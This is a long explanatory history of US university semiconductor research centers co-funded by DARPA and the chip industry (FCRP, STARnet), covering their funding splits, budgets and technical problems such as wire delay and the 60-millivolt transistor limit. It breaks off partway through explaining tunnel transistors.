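# University Research Centers Co-Funded by DARPA and the Chip Industry: FCRP, STARnet and JUMP

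## Why chip companies and the Pentagon paid for university research together

Since 1998, American semiconductor companies and the US Department of Defense have jointly paid for research centers at universities. A center is a team of professors from several universities, with one university in the lead, who work for some years on a single theme such as the wiring inside a chip. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a non-profit consortium of chip companies, runs the centers. The government's share comes mainly from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Four programs have followed one another:

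- the Focus Center Research Program (FCRP), 1998–2012
- STARnet, 2013–2017
- the Joint University Microelectronics Program (JUMP), 2018–2022
- JUMP 2.0, since 2023

The chip companies compete with one another, and they want sales while the Pentagon wants better weapons. The companies and the Pentagon have still pooled their money for research for more than 25 years. The programs may therefore be a model for AI safety research, which governments and rival AI developers could also fund together.

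### Scaling, and why research had to start early

A chip is a small piece of silicon with a great many transistors, which are electrical switches, and layers of metal wire that connect them. Nearly all digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, which pairs two opposite kinds of transistor so that only one is on at any time. The pair consumes power only when it switches, as Khan explains in *Scaling Moore's Wall* (2017), a history of how the industry organized its research. By the end of the 1980s, heat and power had become a main worry for chip designers, and the leading products had converged on CMOS.

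For decades engineers improved chips mainly by shrinking the transistors, which they call scaling. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild and later a co-founder of Intel, projected that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised the interval to two years. The industry kept to this projection, known as Moore's law, largely because companies planned their work around it, though nothing in physics guarantees it. In 1974 a group at IBM under Robert Dennard had shown how to scale a transistor by reducing its dimensions and voltage together and adjusting the impurities in its silicon, so that the smaller device still worked.

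Each generation of chips has features about 70 percent as wide as those of the one before. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5, a transistor takes up half the area, and the same silicon holds twice as many. Larger wafers and better manufacturing also lowered costs. Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues (2002), in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, put the resulting fall in the cost of each function on a chip at 25 to 30 percent a year and called it the engine of the industry's growth.

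A new generation of chips arrived every two or three years, but the materials and machines behind it could take far longer to develop. IBM spent decades on the research that let chipmakers replace aluminum wiring with copper. Other projects failed, including one IBM began in 1967 to build computers from superconducting circuits. IBM gave up on it in 1983. By then, technical problems remained unsolved, and ordinary silicon had improved so fast that superconducting circuits had little advantage left. Research for a given generation therefore had to begin several generations ahead, when nobody could know which line of work would succeed.

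### Why one company will not pay

Copper wiring also shows the problem with leaving such research to individual firms, because IBM paid for work that also benefited its rivals. Khan reports that within a few years of IBM's success, other companies were using copper in production, many without ever having done basic research on it.

At a symposium whose proceedings appear in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), Moore argued that companies cannot fully capture the benefits of long-term, high-risk research because the results may be unexpected or arrive much later than planned. A company that expects this will spend less on such research than would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole.

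A shared fund can pay for research that no company would fund alone. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $3 million to each of ten companies. A company that paid for it alone would lose $7 million, but if all ten put in $1 million each, each comes out $2 million ahead. This works only for precompetitive research, meaning research early enough that rivals will pay for it together and share the results. Once a result is close to a product, a company wants to keep it for itself.

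Each company would do better still by staying out of the fund and using the results anyway, so a fund has to give its members something that outsiders lack. SRC's statement of its purpose, quoted by the National Research Council, lists early research results and well-trained graduates. Fewer companies also remain to share the cost. Khan cites a count of 29 firms with their own leading-edge factories in 2001 and 8 by 2015.

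Large companies had once paid for such research alone, in central laboratories. In 1960, researchers at Bell Labs, owned by the telephone company AT&T, built the first workable version of the transistor that CMOS uses. Khan traces how this changed from the 1980s on. Bell Labs changed direction after the breakup of AT&T. General Electric bought RCA in 1986 to get the television network NBC, and promptly abandoned RCA's laboratory in Princeton. IBM kept its basic research but tied it more closely to products, and Texas Instruments closed its central laboratory in the 1990s. Development costs were rising and product cycles were getting shorter, so companies moved money to work that would soon help their existing businesses.

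Moore had an interest in making this argument, because Intel had never had a central laboratory and stood to gain if the public paid for research that Intel did not do itself. But Intel's success supports his argument, since it showed that a company could lead the industry while leaving basic research to others. The industry was not short of money for research and development in general. It spent $14 billion on it in 2000, or 14 percent of sales, according to the National Research Council, which also found that the industry spent more on product development than on basic research.

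### What the companies had already built

By the 1990s the chip companies had some experience working together, mostly because of Japanese competition. By the mid-1980s, Japanese firms held over 80 percent of the market for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, and all but one of the American manufacturers had left that market.

Five companies, including Intel, founded the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) in 1977 to represent the industry in trade and government policy. The SIA later took charge of the industry's technical forecasts.

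The SIA set up SRC in January 1982 to fund university research with money from member companies alone. By 2000, SRC was spending roughly $35 million a year to support about 275 professors and more than 800 graduate students at some 65 universities, SIA president George Scalise reported in the National Academies' *The Internationalization of Cooperation*.

Fourteen American chip manufacturers formed SEMATECH in 1987 to work on manufacturing. Its members put in $100 million a year, and the federal government matched it through DARPA. After a poor start, the consortium settled on helping American suppliers build better manufacturing equipment. Federal funding ended in 1996, after the industry decided not to ask for more.

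SEMATECH's members carried on without the subsidy. Kenneth Flamm, an economist who studied the consortium, told the National Research Council symposium that this is a good test of whether firms find such a body worth having. By that test, companies will pay for shared work on near-term manufacturing problems by themselves, at least once the organization exists. But Clark McFadden, the lawyer who chaired the panel, thought SEMATECH would probably not have formed without the government, whose presence made companies feel they could not risk being left out. Moore admitted he was disappointed that almost no companies had joined after the founders, even though the number of American chip companies had grown rapidly. This is what one would expect if outsiders could benefit without paying.

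### What the Pentagon wanted

The armed forces were the chip industry's first important customer, and for a time they required integrated circuits in their systems while commercial buyers still found the chips too expensive. Commercial sales matched military sales in 1966 and then exceeded them by a growing margin. By 2022 weapons systems accounted for about 1 percent of demand, according to slides by Shenoy (2022), a Defense Department official. That share is too small for the Pentagon to steer the industry through its purchases.

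The Pentagon tried paying for its own line of development through the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program, which ran through the 1980s and concentrated on specialized chips for defense. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) recounts that commercial chips were meanwhile beginning to outpace the government's efforts. Khan notes that the program did little for the general-purpose technology that commercial firms needed, and that the SIA cited the growing gap between military needs and the industry's direction as one reason for founding SRC.

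Buying commercial parts was also risky, because the best ones might come from abroad. In a report on the military's dependence on foreign semiconductors, the Defense Science Board (1987), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that every advanced American weapon system used such devices. The board feared that "our capability to field technologically superior weapons may soon be dangerously diminished." *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, a March 1987 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, quoted that sentence and accepted the danger, but argued that the Pentagon was the wrong institution to rescue a commercial industry. That objection was fair, since military and commercial needs had already diverged once.

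University research offered the Pentagon a cheaper way to gain some influence over what chip companies would later be able to sell it, because defense officials could help choose research topics years before the companies committed to a technology. Jan Rabaey, a Berkeley professor who led one of the first centers, wrote in his slides for *The International Semiconductor Roadmap and Its Impact on Semiconductor-Related Research* that the Defense Department's "biggest error" with chips was thinking that it could just buy commercial parts. He listed this under the department's motives for joining.

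DARPA was the natural agency to fund this research for the Pentagon. It had about 120 program managers and a budget of about $3 billion a year (Roll Call, 2011), and it funds research that might greatly benefit defense but could well fail. Defense One's *DARPA funds new electronics revolution* (2017) describes the usual division of labor, in which DARPA takes on work too speculative for chipmakers while the armed services meet immediate needs. DARPA had already become the main funder of alternatives to CMOS as the corporate laboratories withdrew.

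### The roadmap and its red boxes

A forecast brought the two sides together. In 1992 the SIA gathered about 200 people from companies, universities and government for a three-day workshop in Texas, where they wrote down what chips would have to achieve in each of the next five generations, out to 2007. This became the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which covered only mainstream CMOS. Spencer and Seidel give a first-hand account in *International Technology Roadmaps*. Many experts doubted that Moore's law would hold for another fifteen years, but the organizers assumed it would for the 1994 edition because nobody could agree on how to forecast a slowdown. Other countries joined in 1998, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Its last edition came out in 2016.

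The roadmap consisted largely of tables, with a row for each technical requirement and a column for each generation. Colors showed whether a solution existed, was being worked on, or was not in sight. Red meant "no known solutions", which Allan and colleagues explain as no solution in which anyone had reasonable confidence.

One row shows how a red box came about. A thin insulating layer separates the silicon from the gate, the electrode that turns a transistor on and off. The 1997 edition called for this layer to shrink from the equivalent of 4 or 5 nanometers to less than 1 nanometer by 2012. At that thickness, only a few atoms, electrons start to leak straight through. An Intel researcher writing in *Science* in 1999 listed this leakage among the roadblocks that had no known solution. (Chipmakers eventually got past it with new insulating materials, so a red box recorded what people did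 not know and was not a proof that something could not be done.)

The red boxes were also getting closer. The 1997 edition had placed the 100-nanometer generation in 2006, nine years away, and the 1999 edition moved it up to 2005, six years away. Rabaey pointed out this three-year change on his slide about the industry's motives. Burggraaf (2000), reporting on the 1999 edition for a trade magazine, described a "red-box" wall for conventional CMOS beyond that generation.

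SRC's ordinary grants were poorly suited to problems of this kind, and the roadmap had made them even less suitable. SRC had rearranged its research to match the chapters of the 1994 edition, and professors came to frame their work around the needs it listed. According to Khan, this pulled academic research toward the industry's most pressing short-term problems. But the 1994 edition also had a section titled "Needs Not Addressed", which called for research into new kinds of device. The SIA and SRC later commissioned an analysis, which found that industry and government together were spending too little on long-term research to deal with the obstacles ahead. It recommended that universities fill much of the "research funding gap". The industry was judging its own needs, with public money at stake, so the estimated size of the gap should be treated with some caution. The closed laboratories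 and the red boxes make it easier to believe that a gap existed.

As SEMATECH's federal funding ended, a council of government, industry and university representatives, formed in 1994, proposed a new program of jointly funded university research. In 1998 SRC created a subsidiary to run it, the Microelectronics Advanced Research Corporation (MARCO), with money from chipmakers, their equipment suppliers and the Defense Department. According to the National Research Council, the centers would work on problems normally eight years away from commercial use. The Pentagon's budget entry for its contribution, *Government/Industry Co-sponsorship of University Research*, lists educating students as a purpose alongside the long-term research.

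### How a co-funded center works

One of the first two centers, which studied the wiring between transistors, is a typical example. The sponsors took its theme from the barriers in the roadmap, and DARPA issued a call for proposals. Georgia Tech submitted one as the lead university of a team that included MIT, Stanford, Cornell, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the State University of New York at Albany. Industry and DARPA staff reviewed the proposals together, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows technology policy, and a Governing Council of the sponsors' representatives made the final choice. A center's money supports professors and their graduate students at every university in the team, under a director at the lead university. Companies assign engineers, whom SRC calls liaisons, to follow particular research tasks and bring the results back to their employers. A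 promising result can lead to a proposal for one of SRC's ordinary grants, or a company can use it directly in its own development work.

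## 1998–2012: the Focus Center Research Program

### The bargain of 1997 and 1998

The sponsors agreed how to split the cost before they chose any universities. Munro reported in *Key Legislators Back Federal R&D Support* (1997) that White House officials had offered to pay a quarter. By the time the SIA announced the program, industry had agreed to cover the rest. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, reported that the SIA's member companies would pay 50 percent, American suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials 25 percent, and the Department of Defense 25 percent. The universities did not have to contribute money.

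On these terms, the program funded four dollars of research for every dollar the Pentagon contributed, and two for every dollar the chip companies contributed as a group.

Accounts of the program's planned budget differ. An SIA spokesman told Munro that spending would start at $8 million in the first year and reach $60 million a year from the fifth. SSTI's *New Microelectronics Program Being Planned* also gives $60 million a year, split among six centers at about $10 million each. Tech Monitor reported $100 million a year, with $60 million for the six centers and $40 million for MARCO to manage them. The lower figure is easier to believe, because a university program is unlikely to spend 40% of its budget on management. SSTI's *Microelectronics Research Centers Selected* also supports it, putting total funding at up to $600 million over ten years, or up to $60 million a year on average.

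The first two centers, however, had funding only through 2001, and the sponsors meant to review their first two years before deciding how many more to open and how much funding to give them. The plan called for large blocks of money, so that each team would reach a "critical mass", and for visiting company scientists to take an active part. It also made willingness to work with other universities a key criterion for selection.

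### From two centers to six

The sponsors picked teams led by Berkeley and Georgia Tech in 1998. The ten universities on Berkeley's team would work on the software that engineers use to design and test chips, and the six on Georgia Tech's team would work on the wiring.

New York State soon became a fourth kind of sponsor for the wiring center, putting $15 million over three years into the part run by the University at Albany and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. MARCO contributed $5.85 million to the same part, and private companies promised $24 million in cash and infrastructure, according to the University at Albany. MARCO's share was about 13 percent of the New York total. The official split of 50, 25 and 25 percent describes the shared pool, and a university that also got money from its state government might have several times as much to spend as the pool gave it.

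In October 2000 the sponsors asked for proposals for more centers. The joint call, DARPA's *Semiconductor Technology Focus Center Research Program* (2000), offered about $100 million over the next three years for new and existing centers combined. Only American universities and their research institutes could receive the money. Winners would get up to three years of funding, renewable for three more. MARCO expected to contribute "more than half" of the total, a weaker commitment than the three quarters industry had originally agreed to.

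The call named one theme covering materials and devices and another covering circuits and software. A third category was for any other area where the sponsors could expect "difficult or intractable problems". The sponsors planned one award in each category, but only two centers opened in 2001, one for each named theme. MIT's team set out to shrink CMOS transistors as far as possible and to try combining them with newer devices, such as transistors made from carbon nanotubes (cylinders of carbon atoms a few nanometers wide or less). Carnegie Mellon's team worked on circuits, especially the analog ones that connect a digital chip to radio signals and sensors.

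In March 2001 the SIA announced that it would double the program's size. The industry was entering one of the sharpest slumps in its history, and two years later the National Research Council wrote that economic conditions had made the timing of the increase uncertain.

UCLA's center for new nanometer-scale materials had opened by March 2004. An industry press release, Business Wire's *Semiconductor Industry Expands Multi-Million Dollar University Research* (2004), put the program's budget for that fiscal year at $29 million and the number of universities at 31. In 2009 Berkeley began leading a second center, for systems of many connected devices, which brought the total number of centers to six.

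The program reached the planned number of centers, but each had less money than intended. In 2004 the average was $5.8 million per center, a little over half of the planned $10 million. The teams had also grown. Georgia Tech's had gone from 6 universities to 13, so if it received the average, each university got about $450,000 a year. Under the original plan, each of the first six would have received almost $1.7 million. Such small shares are hard to reconcile with the idea of a critical mass, although a larger team also gave the sponsors access to more professors and graduate students.

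### How the Pentagon's share grew

The Pentagon's quarter of the funding came at first from Government/Industry Co-sponsorship of University Research (GICUR), a small fund in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Under GICUR, the Pentagon and an industry pooled their money, chose research areas together and shared the management. DARPA handled the chip centers for the office and added money from its own budget.

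At first, GICUR funded both chip research and a project on how failures spread through networks such as battlefield communications, so the $6.1 million for fiscal 2000 in the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2001) covers both. (The federal fiscal year begins the previous October.) The department had its own interests within the chip research, especially radar and other high-frequency equipment, which often uses gallium arsenide instead of silicon. It required industry to contribute at least three dollars for every dollar the department spent, which corresponds to the department's 25 percent share.

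By 2004 the government was already paying more than that, contributing $10 million of the $29 million, or 34 percent. SIA president George Scalise said in the March 2004 press release that Congress needed to add $20 million for fiscal 2005 to match $20 million from industry. The industry argued that companies spend their research money on products and manufacturing, while the government more often sponsors fundamental research at universities.

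This argument is weakened by the fact that the companies could have afforded to pay for the whole program themselves. The same release put the industry's research and development spending at $14 billion in 2003, and its $20 million for the centers was about 0.14 percent of that. But Moore's argument about shared results applies even to companies that could afford the research alone.

The industry soon won agreement on the principle, but the money took longer. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005) shows that the required match had fallen from three dollars to one. The department had planned no funding for GICUR in fiscal 2005, but Congress added $7 million.

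Congress had done something similar for fiscal 2002. In June 2001, three months after the SIA's announcement about doubling, the Department of Defense halved its request for that year to $3.4 million. Congress appropriated $10.2 million, of which $9.2 million remained after later reductions, according to the department's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2002).

The 2004 press release shows one reason for this support. It quoted ten members of Congress, six of whom praised a university in their own state or district. One of the six, Jerry Lewis, chaired the House subcommittee on defense appropriations and was "particularly pleased" that the University of California, Riverside, had a place in the newest center. Large teams may have spread the research money thin, but they also gave more members of Congress a reason to defend the funding.

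In 2005 the department announced that DARPA would take over GICUR's part of the program from fiscal 2006. But Congress put $10 million back into GICUR for that year, according to the Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006). For fiscal 2007 the department requested $10 million in DARPA's budget and again nothing for GICUR. Members of the U.S. Senate (2006) then wrote to the leaders of their defense appropriations subcommittee to ask for another $10 million through GICUR. They said this would bring federal funding to $20 million, which industry would match dollar for dollar. They also cited a Defense Science Board task force that had recommended in 2005 that the Pentagon spend more on the program. Congress added $8 million, according to the Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2007).

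The yearly amounts below come from these budget documents and five later ones. The Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2008) covers the last GICUR funding, and the department's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2008) covers the first years of DARPA's budget line. The remaining amounts are in DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2010), *RDT&E Project Justification* (2012) and *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013).

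| Fiscal year | Amount ($ million) | Budget line |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.1 | GICUR, including the networks project |
| 2001 | 6.7 | GICUR |
| 2002 | 9.2 | GICUR |
| 2003 | 3.5 | GICUR (request) |
| 2004 | 6.5 | GICUR |
| 2005 | 6.5 | GICUR |
| 2006 | 9.6 | GICUR |
| 2007 | 7.5 and 20.4 | GICUR and DARPA |
| 2008 | 18.2 | DARPA, including 8.0 under the GICUR name |
| 2009 | 20.5 | DARPA |
| 2010 | 20.4 | DARPA |
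| 2011 | 20.4 | DARPA |
| 2012 | 16.6 | DARPA |

The amounts for 2002, 2008 and 2010 are estimates made during those years. Up to 2006, the table leaves out what DARPA added from its own budget. In 2004 this was probably about $3.5 million, since the government's total was $10 million and GICUR provided $6.5 million. The two amounts for 2007 may overlap, because the department had transferred Congress's $8 million from DARPA's line to GICUR. Federal money stayed close to $20 million a year from 2008 through 2011. In 2012 DARPA spent $16.6 million of a planned $20.4 million. By then the sponsors were calling for proposals for a successor program.

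DARPA paid its share to MARCO under an "other transaction", a type of agreement exempt from most government purchasing rules. AFCEA's *Microelectronics Awarded DARPA Contract* reports one such payment of $12.7 million for the second year of the program's fifth phase.

Under the original plan, industry would have paid $45 million of the $60 million a year and the Pentagon $15 million, a ratio of three to one. The arrangement that the senators described in 2006, within a decade of the program's start, came to $40 million, split equally. The government was paying $5 million more than planned and industry $25 million less, though the companies did keep paying through a severe slump that many corporate research budgets would not have survived.

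### Why wires came to limit the speed of chips

Transistors get faster as they shrink, but wires do not. To send a signal, a circuit must charge a wire to a new voltage. The wire's resistance limits how quickly charge can flow into it, and its capacitance is the amount of charge it needs for each volt. The product of the two is a rough measure of the delay.

A copper wire 10 millimeters long would cross much of a chip. If the wire is about 0.2 micrometers wide and 0.4 high, each millimeter has a resistance of roughly 200 ohms and a capacitance of roughly 0.2 picofarads. The whole wire then has about 2,000 ohms and 2 picofarads, and their product is 4 nanoseconds. The far end gets halfway to its new voltage in about 40 percent of that time, or 1.6 nanoseconds. A processor running at one gigahertz starts a new step every nanosecond, so the signal arrives too late for the next step even if the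 transistors take no time.

A wire's delay grows with the square of its length, because resistance and capacitance both increase in proportion to length. A 1-millimeter wire has a resistance of 200 ohms and a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads. Their product is 0.04 nanoseconds, a hundredth of the delay of a 10-millimeter wire.

If wires in the next generation of chips are 70 percent as wide and 70 percent as high, a wire of the same length has half the cross-section and therefore twice the resistance. Its capacitance hardly changes, because the wires are thinner but also closer together. The delay of a wire that crosses the whole chip therefore doubles, while the transistors at either end become faster. Short wires inside a small circuit also shrink in length, so their delay is 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 times the old one, or about the same. Since even these wires get no faster, wires account for a larger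 share of the total delay with each generation. The National Research Council described the time that circuits need to communicate with one another as increasingly the "pacing item" for the whole chip.

Researchers can reduce the delay in a wire by finding metals that conduct better, which lowers the resistance, or insulating materials that lower the capacitance. The department's 2001 budget sheet listed both as aims for the centers. Designers can also cut a long wire into short pieces with an amplifier between them. Ten 1-millimeter pieces have a combined delay of 0.4 nanoseconds instead of 4, plus whatever the amplifiers add, but the amplifiers take up space and consume power. Designers can avoid some long wires by keeping circuits close to the data they need. The most radical option is to replace long metal wires with light or radio signals sent across the chip, which Georgia Tech's center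 also investigated.

The center had some success with optical links. According to the department's 2005 budget document, the center's researchers combined optical materials with silicon, built working links and measured their power use and error rates. The department repeated these achievements in nearly the same words for 2005, 2006 and 2007. This makes it hard to tell from the budget documents how much progress the team made in any one year, though they are good evidence that the work took place.

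In 2011, researchers in the program demonstrated a germanium modulator that used 14 femtojoules per bit. A modulator is the part of an optical link that writes data onto a beam of light. Charging the 10-millimeter wire described above to one volt takes about 2,000 femtojoules. The modulator's figure leaves out the laser and detector that an optical link also needs, but the difference explains why the sponsors kept paying for this line of work.

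### Designing chips that nobody can fully check

Berkeley's center was called the Gigascale Silicon Research Center because its founders expected future chips to hold about a billion devices. It worked on the problem that engineers were losing the ability to design such chips correctly in a reasonable time. The department wanted designs that engineers could complete quickly and verify, meaning they could show that a chip would work as intended before it was manufactured.

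Verification gets harder much faster than chips get bigger. A circuit that stores 100 bits can be in 2^100 states, or about 10^30. A computer checking a billion states per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all, and real chips store many millions of bits. Engineers have better methods than trying every state, but verification still gets harder with each generation of chips.

The center's main answer was platform-based design. Engineers begin with a platform, a standard arrangement of processors, memory and connections whose behavior they already know. They then describe what the new product should do, decide which parts of the platform will do it, and design new circuits only where the platform falls short.

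The gain can be very large if the boundaries between the parts are clear. Suppose the 100-bit circuit consists of two halves of 50 bits, and engineers can check each half by itself. Each half has about 10 to the power of 15 states, and the same computer can check both in 26 days. But if the halves affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, checking them separately proves little about the whole circuit, so much of the work in this approach goes into defining how the parts may interact. A company also gives up some performance, because a standard platform will seldom suit a product as well as a chip designed for it.

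By 2004 the Berkeley team was trying to extend the method from digital circuits to analog ones. Analog design is harder because a signal can take any value in a range, and small disturbances from neighboring circuits change it. According to the department's 2008 budget sheet, the program had shown by 2007 that engineers could use platforms to design and redesign complex military chips quickly. The researchers also built models that let designers estimate how a change in manufacturing technology would affect future chips. The models were useful to sponsors who had to decide years in advance which problems to work on.

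Another project instead allowed a chip to make mistakes, as long as something caught them. The energy a digital circuit uses in switching is proportional to the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage from 1 volt to 0.7 cuts that energy by about half. Manufacturers normally keep the voltage well above the minimum, because a circuit that gets too little may be too slow and produce a wrong result. Researchers at the Berkeley center ran the main processor at a very low voltage and added a more reliable circuit to find and correct the processor's errors. As long as errors are rare, the lower voltage saves more energy than the checking uses.

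The idea fit the industry's own 2001 roadmap, which, as the National Research Council summarized it, suggested that companies might cut the cost of manufacturing, verification and testing if they stopped requiring every device on a chip to work perfectly. The idea also mattered to the other centers, because many of the devices they hoped would replace or extend the silicon transistor were unreliable. Carnegie Mellon's team studied how to compute with faulty components for the same reason.

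Much of what DARPA reported for the program's final year concerned materials other than silicon. Researchers had raised the current in a gallium nitride power transistor by a record 50 percent. They had also packed carbon nanotubes seven times more densely than before, at 100 per square micrometer, but transistors made this way carried only half the current a practical chip would need.

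## 2013–2017: STARnet and the search for successors to the silicon transistor

### The same money for a longer horizon

FCRP ended on January 31, 2013. Earlier that month DARPA and the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) had announced its successor, the Semiconductor Technology Advanced Research Network (STARnet), with six new centers and $194 million over five years. SRC later gave the total as $202 million. Either figure comes to about $40 million a year, the same amount the senators had cited for FCRP in 2006. Berkeley and UCLA led centers again, and Michigan, Minnesota, Notre Dame and Illinois led the others. Georgia Tech, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, which had led centers under FCRP, took part only as members of other universities' teams.

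STARnet had nearly the same budget as FCRP but different instructions. FCRP had taken its themes from the barriers in the industry's roadmap. DARPA (2013) expected chipmakers to keep shrinking transistors without its help, but it thought this would bring mostly "evolutionary improvements" and wanted the universities to look further ahead. HPCwire's *DARPA-Led STARnet Alliance Seeks Revolution in Chip Design* (2013) reported that SRC expected the results to become commercially viable in 10 to 15 years. FCRP's horizon had been about eight years. HPCwire also described the centers as removing barriers that the roadmap had identified, so the break with the roadmap was only partial.

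Eight companies helped fund STARnet. Five made chips (GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments), and Applied Materials made chipmaking equipment. The other two, Raytheon and United Technologies, were defense contractors, so some of the money the program counted as industry funding came from companies that sold to the Pentagon.

DARPA also wanted to learn from the companies where commercial chips were heading. It explained in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) that this knowledge helped it spend its limited money on technology that would set American forces apart.

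### What DARPA paid

Officially, industry paid 60 percent and DARPA 40 percent. Each DARPA dollar funded $2.50 of research, compared with $2 under the equal split of 2006 and $4 under the original plan for FCRP. On an annual budget of $40 million, DARPA would have paid $16 million and the companies $24 million, an average of $3 million per company.

DARPA's budget lines were larger than that. The agency requested $22.7 million for fiscal 2013. It then budgeted $20 million a year for 2014 and 2015 (DARPA, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, February 2015) and $18 million a year for 2016 and 2017 (DARPA, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, 2017). If the full $98.7 million had gone to the centers, DARPA would have paid about half of the program's cost.

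The payments to MARCO fit the official share better. Nicholas, in *MARCO to Continue Support for DARPA's Multi-University Research Network Devt Program*, reported $15.5 million for the fifth year, which is 39 percent of $40 million. AFCEA lists a STARnet award of $15,549,979, which may be the same payment, and its *DARPA Aims to Maintain U.S. Microelectronics Edge* lists another of $13.5 million. DARPA may have spent the rest of the budget line on overseeing the program, but its published figures do not show whether it did. The best estimate is that DARPA contributed 40 percent of the shared pool.

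As under FCRP, the sponsors spread the money over a growing number of people. SRC counted 145 professors and about 400 graduate students at 39 universities when the program began. By 2017, DARPA counted 188 professors and 628 students at 46 universities. If the budget stayed at $40 million a year, the average per professor fell from about $275,000 to about $215,000.

### Six centers and their targets

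DARPA put numbers on most of what it hoped to get. The table gives the main targets from its April 2013 budget document.

| Center | Lead university | Subject | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAME | UCLA | New materials for logic and memory | Switches that work at 0.1 volts and use 100 to 10,000 times less energy; memory 25 times denser, with 100 times less leakage |
| C-SPIN | Minnesota | Devices based on electron spin | 100 times less energy than CMOS; devices that can shrink below 10 nanometers |
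| LEAST | Notre Dame | Low-voltage transistors | A turn-on as far as possible below the limit of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current |
| SONIC | Illinois | Computing with unreliable parts | 100 times better energy efficiency; 10,000 times more robustness to errors |
| C-FAR | Michigan | Highly parallel computers | 10 to 100 times better energy efficiency |
| TerraSwarm | Berkeley | City-wide networks of sensors and devices | No numerical target |

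FAME, C-SPIN and LEAST were to discover new materials and devices. FAME's target was 0.1 volts. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts cuts the energy 49-fold. Even the smallest reduction on DARPA's list, 100-fold, required some further improvement in the device.

C-SPIN worked with electron spin, which makes each electron act as a tiny magnet. A magnet keeps its direction when the power is off, so a processor built from magnets could shut down between tasks without losing data. An ordinary processor must either keep drawing power or save its data elsewhere first.

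The other three centers were to build systems from technology that already existed or soon would. SONIC extended FCRP's work on tolerating errors in chips. DARPA pointed out that image processing and communications often do not need perfect answers. For example, if a circuit averages 10,000 pixels and makes an independent random error of 10 percent on each, the errors mostly cancel. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of pixels, to about 0.1 percent, so a designer can use cheaper, less reliable circuits for the individual pixels. The method works much less well when one wrong bit can ruin the result, as in a bank balance.

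C-FAR designed computers for 2020 to 2030 that would use ordinary CMOS chips and do many operations in parallel. TerraSwarm studied ways for many applications to share the sensors and devices across a city, on a normal day and during an earthquake or a terrorist attack.

Some targets were more demanding than others. C-SPIN had to "demonstrate" its hundredfold saving, while C-FAR only had to investigate the potential for one, which it could do through a good study without building a better computer. The targets measured against CMOS also became harder to meet as silicon improved, a problem IBM had encountered with superconducting circuits in the 1980s.

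DARPA's expectations for the new devices seem to have become more modest over the five years. In 2013 and 2015, it expected them to replace the CMOS-based projects at the systems centers as they matured. By 2017, it expected only that the systems centers would use the devices to improve their designs. The program's closing entry, in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018), kept the weaker wording in the past tense.

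### Why a transistor needs so much voltage

LEAST had the most precisely defined problem of the six STARnet centers. Electrons flow through a transistor from one end, the source, to the other, the drain. When the transistor is off, an energy barrier between the two blocks the electrons. A voltage on the gate lowers this barrier.

Some electrons get over the barrier even when the transistor is off. Heat gives the electrons in the source a range of energies, and the number with at least an extra energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A gate voltage V lowers the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron, so it can multiply the current by at most e^(qV/kT). The voltage S that multiplies the current by ten follows from this:

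e^(qS/kT) = 10, so S = (kT/q) × ln 10

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT/q is 25.9 millivolts. Multiplying it by ln 10, or 2.30, gives about 60 millivolts. Real transistors need somewhat more because part of the gate's voltage is lost before it reaches the barrier. Better designs can approach 60 millivolts but cannot get below it. Replacing silicon with another material does not lower the limit as long as electrons still have to climb over a barrier. Cooling does lower it, since S is proportional to temperature. The limit is about 15 millivolts at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but refrigerating every phone and server would use far more energy than it saved.

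If a transistor has to carry 100,000 times as much current when it is on as when it is off, which is five factors of ten, the gate voltage must change by at least 5 × 60 = 300 millivolts. That only just turns the transistor on. Designers need several tenths of a volt more for enough current to switch the next circuit quickly, which is why processors run at around 0.7 volts or more.

Designers could make transistors turn on at a lower voltage, but each 60-millivolt reduction multiplies the leakage by ten. A chip with a billion transistors that each leak one nanoampere leaks one ampere in total. Lowering their turn-on voltage by 120 millivolts would raise the idle chip's leakage to 100 amperes. Dennard's scaling rules called for voltage to fall along with transistor dimensions, and this leakage is the main reason chipmakers could no longer follow them.

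A transistor that needed only 30 millivolts for each factor of ten could cover the same range with 150 millivolts. Lowering a 0.7-volt supply by the 150 millivolts saved would cut switching energy by 38 percent. Lowering it to 0.3 volts would cut the energy by more than 80 percent, but the transistor would then have to produce a strong current with only the remaining 150 millivolts.

### Going through the barrier instead of over it

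The tunnel transistor avoids the limit by changing how electrons enter the channel, the region between source and drain. In a perfect semiconductor crystal, electrons can have energies only within certain bands. An energy gap separates the valence band, which is almost full, from the conduction band above it, which is almost empty. In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass from the valence band of the source into the conduction band of the channel by quantum tunneling, which lets a particle cross a thin barrier without enough energy to climb over it.

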